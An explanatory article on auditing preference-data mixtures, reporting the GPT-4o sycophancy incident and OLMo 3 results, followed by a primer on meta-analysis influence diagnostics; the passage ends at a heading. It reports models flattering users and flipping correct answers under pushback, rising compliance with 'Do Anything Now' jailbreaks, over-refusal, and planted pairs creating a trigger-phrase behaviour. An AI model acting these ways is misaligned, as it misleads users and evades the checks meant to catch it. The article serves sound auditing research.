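# Auditing preference data mixtures for sources that dominate refusals, sycophancy and harmful compliance

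## What is a preference data mixture, and when does one source dominate it?

After its initial training on raw text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers, producing the SFT checkpoint. In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from preference pairs, each of which marks one answer to a prompt as better than another. A preference data mixture is the pool of all pairs used in one training run. The pairs nearly always come from several sources, such as paid annotators, users of a product and, increasingly, other language models. Auditing a mixture means finding out which source accounts for a behaviour of the finished model, and whether one source shapes that behaviour far more than its size suggests.

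On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Small trials with users had gone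 well, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No evaluation before launch tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its post includes no experiment that retrained the model without the ratings. The thumbs data are therefore only a suspected cause. An audit would have to run that experiment or a substitute that needs less compute.

### How a pair changes a model

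A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser). To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how comparisons come out, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, write it as

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)\big)$$

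where $r^*$ is a hidden quality score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In words: the larger the gap in quality, the more reliably the better response wins. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters. Two poor answers and two excellent ones produce the same probability if the distance between them is the same.

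A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ that approximates the hidden score. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

which falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. The language model then practises on prompts, and reinforcement learning makes its higher-scoring answers more likely. On this route all sources blend into one scoring function before any of them touches the language model.

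Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats the language model's own change in probability as the reward, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT checkpoint. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

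$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda(y_w) - \lambda(y_l)]\big), \qquad \lambda(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The log-ratio $\lambda(y)$ is positive if the model in training is more likely to write $y$ than the reference copy is. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. A larger constant $\beta$ limits drift more, because a smaller change in probability is enough to make the loss on a pair low.

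The loss is an average over pairs, and this already explains why size is a poor guide to influence. If source $s$ contributes $n_s$ of the $N$ pairs, the gradient at any step is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\, g_s$$

with $g_s$ the mean gradient of that source's pairs. When the pairs within a source pull in conflicting directions, their gradients mostly cancel and $g_s$ is small. When every pair differs in the same respect, the gradients add up, and a source with 5% of the data can move a behaviour more than one with 50%.

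### What a real mixture looks like

Most developers don't publish their preference data. The Allen Institute for AI does, which is why much of the evidence on this subject comes from its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct model contains 259,922 pairs, with prompts from 23 datasets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides these pairs, in round numbers, into three parts.

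| Part | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Model size |
| GPT-judged | 125,000 | Best of four answers from a pool of models | Worst of the four | GPT-4.1's scores |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 | GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B | GPT-3.5 or Qwen3-0.6B | Strength of the model |

In the delta-learning part, a large model and a small model each answer the prompt, and the large model's answer counts as chosen without anyone judging the pair. The method assumes that the difference between two responses teaches more than the quality of either. A slide from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, gives an example. A student model scored 76.0% on grade-school maths problems. Fine-tuning it on answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, but DPO with those same answers as chosen and a much weaker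 model's answers as rejected raised it to 81.5%.

The GPT-judged part is closer to the older practice of having a strong model grade candidates. Ettinger and colleagues found that their first attempt did not improve on their previous dataset, probably because nearly all the models in the pool were good and the pairs had little contrast. They then drew two of the four candidates from weaker models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. This raised the average over nine benchmarks from 55.4 to 57.4. Delta learning alone gave 57.6, and the two methods together gave 60.4.

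The preference training used a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. It made one pass over the data in batches of 128, so there were about 2,000 updates in total and each pair was used in one of them.

### The same pairs, divided four ways

A source is any group of pairs with a common origin, and each pair has several origins. Its prompt comes from a dataset, its responses from two models, and its label from an annotator or a rule. An auditor can group the OLMo 3 set by its 23 prompt datasets or by its three labelling procedures. Grouping by generating model gives a different result, since many of the multi-turn pairs use the same two Qwen models as the delta-learning part, and both models are also in the pool for the judged part. An auditor would learn little here from grouping by annotator, the obvious choice for human-labelled data, because GPT-4.1 did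 all the judging.

These components have separate effects. He and colleagues varied them one at a time, using DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. When they changed only the instructions to the AI annotator, keeping the same prompts and number of pairs, the average benchmark score ranged from 40.3 to 43.5, up from a starting score of 34.0. Successive improvements to annotation, prompt selection and the construction of response pairs added 1.8, 1.1 and 2.5 points, respectively.

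The generating model deserves particular attention, because its traces can hide in data that look clean. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, considered a surface feature $f$, such as the use of bullet points, that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose the chosen model shows it in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, and the two write independently. A classifier that sees only this feature then picks out the chosen response with accuracy

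$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, since the new pairs have the same correlation. Pooling many generators helps because the model that uses more bullet points is then sometimes on the rejected side. But pooling does not remove features that generally correlate with quality across models, such as longer answers from stronger models.

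In their experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original multi-generator data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. In the benchmark averages above, Ettinger and colleagues got about as much from delta learning as from judged pairs on a larger model, so the loss in capability is not settled, though the formula holds either way.

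How an auditor divides the mixture into sources determines what the audit can find. Suppose a tendency in Qwen3-32B's responses causes the unwanted behaviour. The delta-learning and judged parts draw on one shared pool of prompts, so the tendency appears in almost all the prompt datasets. An auditor who retrains with one dataset removed at a time will remove part of the problem each time, roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, and no dataset will stand out. Removing the delta-learning part would expose the problem in one step, and Blank and colleagues did trace most of OLMo 3's rise in sycophancy to that part. Conversely, if a single safety dataset contains badly chosen refusals, dividing the data by generating model spreads the fault over every group.

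A data source's name is not much help in choosing what to put in a mixture. When Ettinger and colleagues increased the share of coding prompts in a trial mixture, the model's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 68.5 to 51.7.

### Three behaviours and their measures

An audit needs a number for each behaviour, and the choice of number can change the verdict.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correcting. Blank and colleagues measured one form of it. They asked a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagreed. Averaged over eleven such challenges, the share of OLMo 3's answers that flipped from right to wrong rose from 12.5% at the SFT checkpoint to 31.6% after DPO. They also tried six challenges that named a specific wrong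 option. On those, the share was already 97.5% at the SFT checkpoint and was 96.7% after DPO. An auditor who used only these six prompts would have concluded that preference training had no effect on sycophancy. Neither set of challenges measures flattery, which was a large part of the problem with GPT-4o.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and harmful compliance is fulfilling a request that the model should refuse. They should be considered together because a crude fix for one worsens the other, since a model that refuses everything never complies with harm. The WildJailbreak test covers both, with 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them. A classifier labels each reply as a refusal or not. The results of Ettinger and colleagues imply that harmful compliance rose from 19.1% to 27.5% between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model, while over-refusal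 fell from 11.9% to 3.6%. The test's summary score, which is the plain average of the two success rates, stayed at 84.5.

The same thing happens one level up, when results are averaged across safety tests. OLMo 3's overall safety score barely changed during DPO, rising from 89.5 to 89.9. But unsafe answers on HarmBench, a set of 320 plainly harmful prompts, fell from 12.3% to 5.7%, while compliance with "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules, rose from 10.0% to 17.1%. An audit that starts from the average would find almost no change to explain. The suite also has no test for sycophancy, a gap OpenAI found in its own checks too.

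### Anomalous, influential, dominant, poisoned

These four words are easy to confuse, and a source can deserve one of them without deserving the rest.

An anomalous source has an effect of its own that differs from the other sources' effects by more than chance and ordinary variation explain. An influential source is one whose removal changes the behaviour of the model. Write $B(M)$ for the rate of some behaviour after training on mixture $M$. The influence of source $s$ is then

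$$\Delta_s = B(M) - B(M \setminus s)$$

Removing any large source will tend to change the model's behaviour a lot, simply because much less training data remains. A source is dominant only if removing it changes the behaviour much more than removing the same number of random pairs does. There is no agreed threshold for "much more", so an auditor has to set one beforehand. The auditor also has to repeat the random removal several times, because training runs differ a little even on identical data. Poisoned data are examples that someone planted to change the model, and measurements of behaviour can't establish that intent on their own.

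Take an invented mixture of 100,000 pairs that raises over-refusal from 5% at the SFT checkpoint to 15%.

| Source | Pairs | Over-refusal without it | Without as many random pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 60,000 | 9% | 9% | Influential, not dominant |
| Safety prompts | 3,000 | 8% | 15% | Dominant |
| One annotator pool | 500 | 15% | 15% | Anomalous, not influential |
| Planted pairs | 200 | 15% | 15% | Poisoned, with no visible influence |

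The general chat data affect refusals only because there are so many pairs. The safety prompts make up 3% of the pairs but account for most of the increase in refusals, though nobody planted them and they may be useful in other ways. The annotator pool is anomalous because a model trained on its pairs alone refuses less than the SFT checkpoint, while training on any other source alone increases refusals or has no effect. Its 500 pairs are too few to make a difference in the mixture. The planted pairs teach the model to refuse whenever a certain phrase appears, but they don't change the measured refusal rate because no test prompt contains the phrase.

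Removal can also miss a source that matters, a problem called masking. If two sources cause the same effect, removing either one leaves the other to produce it, so both look harmless.

### Whole sources or single pairs

There are two broad ways to look for a dominant source. One is to test whole sources, most directly by leave-one-source-out, in which the auditor retrains the model without each source in turn and measures the change. For the OLMo 3 set divided by prompt dataset, that means 23 training runs, plus the random removals for comparison. Medical statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades in meta-analysis, where one study can drive the pooled result, and have developed tests for it. Applying those tests to preference sources is still largely a proposal.

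The other way is to score individual pairs. Retraining once for each of 259,922 pairs is impractical, so data attribution methods use the model's gradients or internal activations to estimate how much each pair contributes to a behaviour. Experiments have tested this approach, mostly in 2025 and 2026 and on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Pair scores don't require dividing the data into sources first, so they can in principle reveal a group of pairs that no auditor had thought to separate. However, they only estimate what retraining would show, whereas removing a source and retraining measures its effect directly.

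## How does meta-analysis find studies that drive or contradict the pooled result?

Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of one question into a single estimate, usually a weighted average. One study can move that average substantially because it is large or because its result is extreme. A study's result can also differ sharply from the others yet barely move the average. Checks for both situations need only the estimated effect and its variance from each study, so in principle they would also work on preference data sources.

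In an invented example, six trials of the same treatment show gains of 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 15 points on a health score. Each result has a sampling variance of 4, or a standard error of 2, so chance alone typically puts a result about 2 points from the trial's true effect.

### Two models of the average

The fixed-effect model assumes that all studies estimate one true effect $\theta$ and differ only through sampling error:

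$$y_i = \theta + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, v_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the effect in study $i$ and $v_i$ its variance. The pooled estimate weights each study by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A trial with four times as many patients has roughly a quarter of the variance, so it gets four times the weight. The six trials in the example have equal weights and a pooled mean of 4.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 5.6. Four of the six results lie below that interval and one lies far above it, so the assumption of a single true effect looks wrong.

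The random-effects model drops it. Each study has its own true effect, and these effects scatter around a mean $\mu$ with a between-study variance $\tau^2$:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad w_i^* = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Because $\tau^2$ enters every weight, a large value makes the weights more equal, and big trials lose much of their extra weight. In the example, the mean stays at 4.0, but the interval widens and now includes zero (−0.4 to 8.4).

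### Measuring the disagreement

The usual starting point is Cochran's $Q$, which adds up the squared distances from the fixed-effect mean, each weighted by precision:

$$Q = \sum_i w_i (y_i - \hat\theta)^2$$

If the $k$ studies differ only through sampling error, $Q$ averages about $k-1$. For the six trials, $Q$ is 37, compared with an expected value of about 5, and the sixth trial contributes 30.25 of the 37. $I^2$ expresses the excess over $k-1$ as a percentage of $Q$, and the DerSimonian-Laird formula uses the excess to estimate the between-study variance. Both are set to zero when $Q$ is below $k-1$.

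$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q} = 86\%, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2/\sum w_i} = \frac{32}{1.25} = 25.6$$

$I^2$ is the share of the variation that sampling error does not explain. That share grows as studies get larger, so it does not measure the amount of disagreement, though people often read it that way, with 25% as low and 75% as substantial. If each of the six trials had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same results would give an $I^2$ of 97%, while $\hat\tau^2$ would only go from 25.6 to 28.6.

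Estimates of $\tau^2$ are also very uncertain when there are few studies. In *Chương 5 Tính không đồng nhất giữa các nghiên cứu*, a textbook chapter on heterogeneity, Harrer and colleagues estimate it at 0.08 from 18 trials of psychotherapies, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.35, more than a tenfold range. Most medical reviews have less data. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues write in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the medical review organisation Cochrane, that most Cochrane reviews have too few studies to investigate reliably why results differ.

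### Why a study has to be left out

The obvious way to check the sixth trial is to divide its distance from the pooled mean by the spread one would expect for that distance. This is the ordinary standardised residual:

$$r_i = \frac{y_i - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{v_i + \hat\tau^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}} = \frac{11}{4.97} = 2.2$$

A study that fits the model falls within ±1.96 about 95% of the time, so 2.2 is only slightly unusual. That is surprisingly low for a trial whose effect is five times the next largest.

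The trouble is that the sixth result went into both halves of the fraction. It pulled the mean towards itself, and it created practically all of the between-study variance against which the formula then measures it. Without it, the other five trials have a mean of 1.8 and a $Q$ of 0.7, well below the 4 that chance would give, so $\hat\tau^2$ drops to zero. Comparing the sixth trial with these five gives the deleted residual, also known as the externally standardised residual:

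$$t_i = \frac{y_i - \hat\mu_{-i}}{\sqrt{v_i + \hat\tau^2_{-i} + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{-i})}} = \frac{13.2}{2.19} = 6.0$$

The subscript $-i$ means "estimated without study $i$". The distance grew by only a fifth, from 11 to 13.2. Most of the change comes from the denominator, which shrank by more than half.

With equal variances, the ordinary residual cannot exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$ whenever $\hat\tau^2$ is above zero, which is 2.24 for six studies. If the sixth trial had found an effect of 1,500 points, its ordinary residual would still be 2.24, because the estimated variance would have grown with the effect. Its deleted residual would be 684.

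### The deletion diagnostics

Viechtbauer and Cheung adapted a set of such checks from linear regression to meta-analysis in 2010. Viechtbauer's free package metafor computes them, and its manual page *influence.rma.uni.Rd* gives most of the cut-offs below. In the table, $h_i$ is the hat value and $p$ is the number of coefficients in the model, which is 1 when the model estimates only a mean.

| Diagnostic | Formula | Usual cut-off | Sixth trial |
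|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted residual | $t_i$, as above | ±1.96 | 6.0 |
| Leave-one-out estimate | $\hat\mu_{-i}$ | None | 1.8 |
| DFFITS | $(\hat\mu - \hat\mu_{-i}) / \sqrt{h_i (v_i + \hat\tau^2_{-i})}$ | $3\sqrt{p/(k-p)}$, here 1.34 | 2.7 |
| Cook's distance | $(\hat\mu - \hat\mu_{-i})^2 / \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$ | Median of a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom, here 0.45 | 0.98 |
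| Covariance ratio | $\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_{-i}) / \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)$ | None, but below 1 means removal adds precision | 0.16 |
| Hat value | $w_i^* / \sum_j w_j^*$ | $3p/k$, here 0.5 | 0.17 |
| DFBETAS | $(\hat\mu - \hat\mu_{-i}) \sqrt{\sum_j 1/(v_j + \hat\tau^2_{-i})}$ | ±1 | 2.7 |

The deleted residual measures how badly a study fits, and the leave-one-out estimate is the pooled result without that study. Removing the other five trials one at a time gives means between 4.2 and 4.6.

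DFFITS, Cook's distance and DFBETAS all start from the same shift in the pooled mean, here 2.2 points, but scale it differently. DFFITS divides the shift by a standard error that uses the between-study variance of the remaining trials. Cook's distance squares the shift and divides it by the variance of the full analysis, which the outlier has inflated. As a result, the square of DFFITS is four times the square of its cut-off (7.3 against 1.8), while Cook's distance is only about twice its cut-off (0.98 against 0.45). In a model like this one, a single outlier's Cook's distance can never exceed 1. DFBETAS measures the change in one coefficient, and equals DFFITS when the model estimates only a mean and the variances are equal.

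A study's hat value is its share of the weight, and it does not depend on how unusual the study's result is. All six trials have the same share, so the sixth does not stand out on this check.

Removing the sixth trial makes the pooled effect statistically significant, even though that trial showed the biggest benefit. The mean falls by more than half, but the covariance ratio shows that its variance falls by 84%, and the 95% interval then runs from 0.05 to 3.55.

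The metafor package computes these numbers by refitting the model $k$ times, which takes seconds. Linear regression has algebraic shortcuts that avoid refitting, and influence functions for neural networks developed from the same idea.

### Outlying, influential, or both

The sixth trial fails nearly every check, but real studies often fail only one kind of check. Viechtbauer (2010) used *metafor* to analyze 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. On average, the vaccine cut the risk of infection to 0.49 times the risk without it. The trials disagree strongly, with a $Q$ of 152 compared with the 12 expected by chance. But no single trial is responsible for the finding, since removing any one of them moves the average only to between 0.45 and 0.53.

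Viechtbauer then added each trial's distance from the equator and year of publication to the model to see whether they explained the disagreement. The expanded model has three coefficients, and different trials stand out than before.

| Trial | Deleted residual | Cook's distance | Hat value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.4 | 7.32 | 0.81 |
| 7 | −2.6 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Trial 4 dominates the coefficients because its combination of latitude and year is unlike that of the other trials. The fitted surface has to pass near it, which keeps its residual small, so an analyst who looked only for extreme results would miss it. That analyst would instead find trials 7 and 13, which fit badly but have little effect on the coefficients.

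Graphs can show both properties at once. Kossmeier, Tran and Voracek (2020) counted 208 kinds, 15 of them meant for checking robustness, outliers and influence, in *Charting the landscape of graphical displays for meta-analysis and systematic reviews*. A Baujat plot is one of the simplest. It puts each study's contribution to $Q$ on the horizontal axis and its effect on the pooled mean on the vertical axis. The sixth invented trial would appear alone in the upper right corner. In the psychotherapy data, two trials with very large effects appear far to the right but fairly low. Harrer and colleagues attribute the low position to the trials' small samples, which give them little weight.

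### Where to draw the line

The metafor manual describes the cut-offs as "(somewhat) arbitrary", and published reviews use different ones. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* uses 1.96 for the residual and 1 for DFBETAS. *Group Psychosocial Interventions Following Acquired Brain Injury* uses 2.6 for the residual and $2/\sqrt{n}$ for DFBETAS, which is 0.178 for its number of results. Eight studies were influential by that stricter DFBETAS limit and a separate limit for Cook's distance. Leaving them out did not change the overall result.

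A residual limit of 1.96 is also expected to produce some false alarms. If 20 studies all fit the model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will exceed the limit. Viechtbauer (2021) includes this calculation in his teaching code in *Open Online R Stream*. One remedy is to raise the limit as the number of studies increases. *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts*, a review of aid programmes, does this with a Bonferroni correction, which would set the limit at about 3.0 for 20 studies.

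The problem gets worse with few studies, because $\hat\tau^2_{-i}$ is then a rough estimate. When the true between-study variance is large, the deleted residual for six equally precise studies follows a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. An ordinary study then falls beyond ±1.96 about 12% of the time, and the correct 5% limit is ±2.8. The invented trial is well beyond that limit, but a real one with a residual of 2.3 would be within it.

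A better way is to compute the limit from the data at hand with a parametric bootstrap. The analyst fits the random-effects model, simulates thousands of meta-analyses from it in which no study is an outlier, and computes the diagnostic for each. The range that holds 95% of the simulated values becomes the limit. The package boutliers (*A R package for implementing outlier detection and influence diagnostics for meta-analysis*) automates this. The simulation uses the between-study variance of the full data, outliers included, so the limit can still be too lenient for diagnostics that depend on that variance.

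Even a well-chosen threshold only shows which results to examine more closely. In *Threshold values for Cook's Distances and DFBETAS*, Thölking (2022) asked a statisticians' mailing list which values to use in a complicated model. Michael Dewey replied that he would doubt the value of any formula for answering the scientific question, and that he saw the diagnostics as a way to find results worth investigating further.

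### When two studies hide each other

Leaving out one study at a time works if there is one outlier, but two outliers can mask each other, and the same masking can hide a preference source. If a seventh trial is added to the example and also finds an effect of 15, the mean rises to 5.6. Removing either of the two extreme trials leaves the other in place, along with most of the between-study variance, so the deleted residual of each is only 1.87. DFFITS is 0.76, below its limit of 1.22, and Cook's distance is 0.41, below its limit of 0.45. Both trials pass every standard check, although removing them together would lower the mean to 1.8 and $\hat\tau^2$ to zero.

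The direct approach is to remove studies in groups, which Viechtbauer's handbook chapter *Model checking in meta-analysis* includes among the deletion diagnostics. Seven studies form 21 pairs, while twenty form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing all of them is still easy because each calculation takes milliseconds.

To make a GOSH (graphical display of study heterogeneity) plot, the analyst fits the model to all $2^k - 1$ non-empty subsets of the $k$ studies and plots each subset's pooled mean against a measure of its heterogeneity. If the studies agree, the points form one roughly symmetrical cloud. The seven invented trials have 127 subsets. The 31 that contain neither extreme trial have means between 1 and 3, and the other 96 have means of 4 or more. The analyst can see the gap between the two groups without first guessing how many outliers there are.

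metafor's *GOSH Plot* page uses a famous case, 16 trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. The smaller trials suggested that magnesium saved lives. Then a trial with 58,050 patients, ISIS-4, found no reduction in deaths. In a model that weights trials by precision, any subset with ISIS-4 in it gives a result close to that of ISIS-4, so colouring those subsets red shows how much depends on one trial.

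In the psychotherapy data, the clustering algorithms in a GOSH analysis flagged the two trials with very large effects and a third trial that the other checks had missed. The third trial's effect of 0.18 is small but not extreme, but the trial is precise and so has a lot of weight. Removing all three lowered $I^2$ from 63% to 5% and the pooled effect from 0.58 to 0.48. Twenty studies already have more than a million subsets, so GOSH software usually draws a random sample of them. The clustering algorithms also need settings for which there are no firm rules.

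Forward search, which Mavridis and colleagues adapted for meta-analysis in 2017, addresses masking by adding studies rather than removing them. It starts with a small group of studies that agree well and adds the best-fitting remaining study at each step, while the analyst watches the estimates. In the seven-trial example, $\hat\tau^2$ would stay at zero for the first five trials, then jump to 25.6 when the first extreme trial entered and to 38 with the second. Outliers enter last, so they can't distort the early estimates. This requires a starting group without outliers, which may not exist if half the studies are unusual.

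### Giving a study less weight

Removing a study sets its weight to zero, which is drastic if the study is only somewhat unusual. Gumedze and Jackson (2011), in *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, proposed a graded version. Their model gives a suspected study $j$ some extra variance of its own:

$$y_j = \mu + u_j + e_j + \delta_j, \qquad \delta_j \sim N(0, \omega_j^2)$$

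With $\omega_j^2 = 0$ the study is like any other. The larger $\omega_j^2$ gets, the smaller the study's weight, which becomes $1/(v_j + \tau^2 + \omega_j^2)$. The analyst fits this model to each study in turn and compares it with the standard random-effects model through a likelihood-ratio statistic:

$$\mathrm{LRT}_j = 2\,(\ell_j - \ell_0)$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the log-likelihood with the extra variance and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood without it. For the sixth of the original six trials, the extra variance is about 169 and the statistic is 9.7. The trial then has 0.5% of the total weight, and the pooled mean becomes 1.86, close to the 1.8 from removing the trial.

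A standard chi-square table is a poor guide to whether 9.7 is large, for three reasons. A variance can't be negative, so the hypothesis of no extra variance lies at the edge of the possible values, where the usual chi-square theory fails. Only one study provides information about $\omega_j^2$. The analyst has also picked the largest statistic from all the studies. Gumedze and Jackson therefore simulated data without outliers, for example 5,000 times, and recorded the largest, second-largest and third-largest statistic in each simulated set. The 95th percentile of each gives separate thresholds for one, two or three outliers.

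They tried the method on three sets of trials.

| Treatment | Trials | Outliers found | Pooled effect | After downweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDP-choline for memory in older patients | 10 | Trial 8 | 0.40 (0.08 to 0.72) | 0.19 (0.06 to 0.32) |
| Magnesium after a heart attack | 16 | None | | |
| Fluoride toothpaste against tooth decay | 70 | Trials 38, 50 and 63 | −0.30 (−0.33 to −0.27) | −0.28 (−0.32 to −0.25) |

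The CDP-choline data are much like the invented example. The statistic for trial 8 was about three times its threshold, and allowing for this outlier halved the estimated effect and removed all the between-study variance. There was still evidence of some benefit, with a narrower interval. The fluoride toothpaste data had three clear outliers among 70 trials, but they hardly changed the pooled result.

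For magnesium, ISIS-4 had the largest outlier statistic of the 16 trials but stayed below the threshold. The random-effects model allows true effects to vary, and the small trials varied so much that one more discordant result was not very unusual. An outlier test therefore can't replace a check on influence, because it does not flag ISIS-4, which overturned a medical consensus and decides the result in a fixed-effect analysis.

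Another approach builds the downweighting into the model from the start, with no need to name a suspect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution for outlier accommodation*, replaced the normal distribution with a $t$ distribution, which allows for more extreme values. Each study's usual weight is then multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + \delta_i^2}, \qquad \delta_i^2 = \frac{(y_i - \mu)^2}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

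The data determine $\nu$, the degrees of freedom. If $\nu$ is 3, a study one standard deviation from the centre keeps its full weight, and a study six standard deviations away keeps a tenth of its weight. When no study is unusual, $\nu$ becomes large and the model reduces to the ordinary one.

### Several outcomes, networks and clusters

Many studies report more than one result. A diagnostic test study, for example, reports how often the test detects a disease and how often it correctly clears a healthy patient. Each figure can look normal even when the combination is unusual, so the analyst needs a residual that accounts for their correlation. *Bayesian influence diagnostics and outlier detection for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) proposes four measures that cover both outcomes together and applies them to ultrasound screening of children for a urinary condition.

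Network meta-analysis compares many treatments at once, although most trials include only two or three of them. In *Outlier detection and influence diagnostics in network meta-analysis*, Noma, Gosho and colleagues (2019) adapted the deleted residual to work separately for each comparison of treatments. They also measured how removing a trial changes the uncertainty and the between-study variance, with bootstrap limits for each measure. A fourth check gives a suspected trial its own mean, whereas Gumedze and Jackson gave it extra variance.

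The test data were 26 trials of blood-pressure drugs, including the Jikei Heart Study, whose main paper *The Lancet* had retracted because of falsified data. All four methods flagged that study and two other trials. Removing the three changed the estimated benefits and the ranking of the drugs. The other two trials had no history of falsified data, and the statistics can't distinguish a fraudulent trial from one whose results differ for legitimate reasons.

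When results come in clusters, such as several measurements from one study or many schools in one district, an analyst can remove single results or whole clusters. Wolfgang Viechtbauer (2021) compared the two on education data in a mailing-list answer. Removing single results suggested two that were somewhat influential, while removing whole districts suggested one influential district, probably the one that contained both. Related results can mask each other's influence, and removing the whole cluster avoids this. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a psychology review, avoided the choice by running every analysis three times, with everything included, without influential outlying results, and without influential outlying studies. The same choice arises with preference datasets that share a generating model.

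### What to do with a flagged study

A flag alone isn't enough reason to remove a study, because the study that disagrees with the others is sometimes right. The Jikei study deserved to be removed, but removing ISIS-4, by far the largest trial in its meta-analysis, would have brought back a benefit that it had failed to find.

Gumedze and Jackson point out that choosing studies by their results also introduces bias. In the six-trial example, an analyst who wants to report a significant benefit has a reason to delete the trial in which the treatment worked best. The analyst could cite that trial's residual of 6.0 to defend the deletion, but a colleague could argue for keeping the trial because nobody had found anything wrong with it.

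Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026), in *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, reanalysed 358 meta-analyses from psychology, psychotherapy and exercise research. They compared keeping every result with four treatments fixed in advance: dropping the most extreme result, dropping those with a deleted residual beyond 3, dropping those with DFBETAS beyond $2/\sqrt{k}$, and pulling the most extreme tenth of the results inwards. The median change in the pooled effect was small, at most 0.047 standard deviations for any treatment. But in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one treatment changed whether the result was statistically significant. Nearly all of these were already close to the significance threshold, and strongly significant results almost never changed. The DFBETAS rule made the most difference.

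The study left out meta-analyses with fewer than ten results because the diagnostics are unreliable at that size. Its reassuring average therefore doesn't extend to small meta-analyses, such as one of six trials.

Viechtbauer and Cheung meant their diagnostics for sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst reports the result with and without the flagged studies, not for routine deletion. The more useful step is to examine an unusual study in detail first, as metafor's *Plot of Influence Diagnostics* page advises, because the reason for its result may be a real difference in the patients, the dose or the setting. In the BCG trials, for example, much of the disagreement followed latitude, and an analyst who had deleted the discordant trials would have been less likely to notice this.

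## How can these checks be run on preference datasets?

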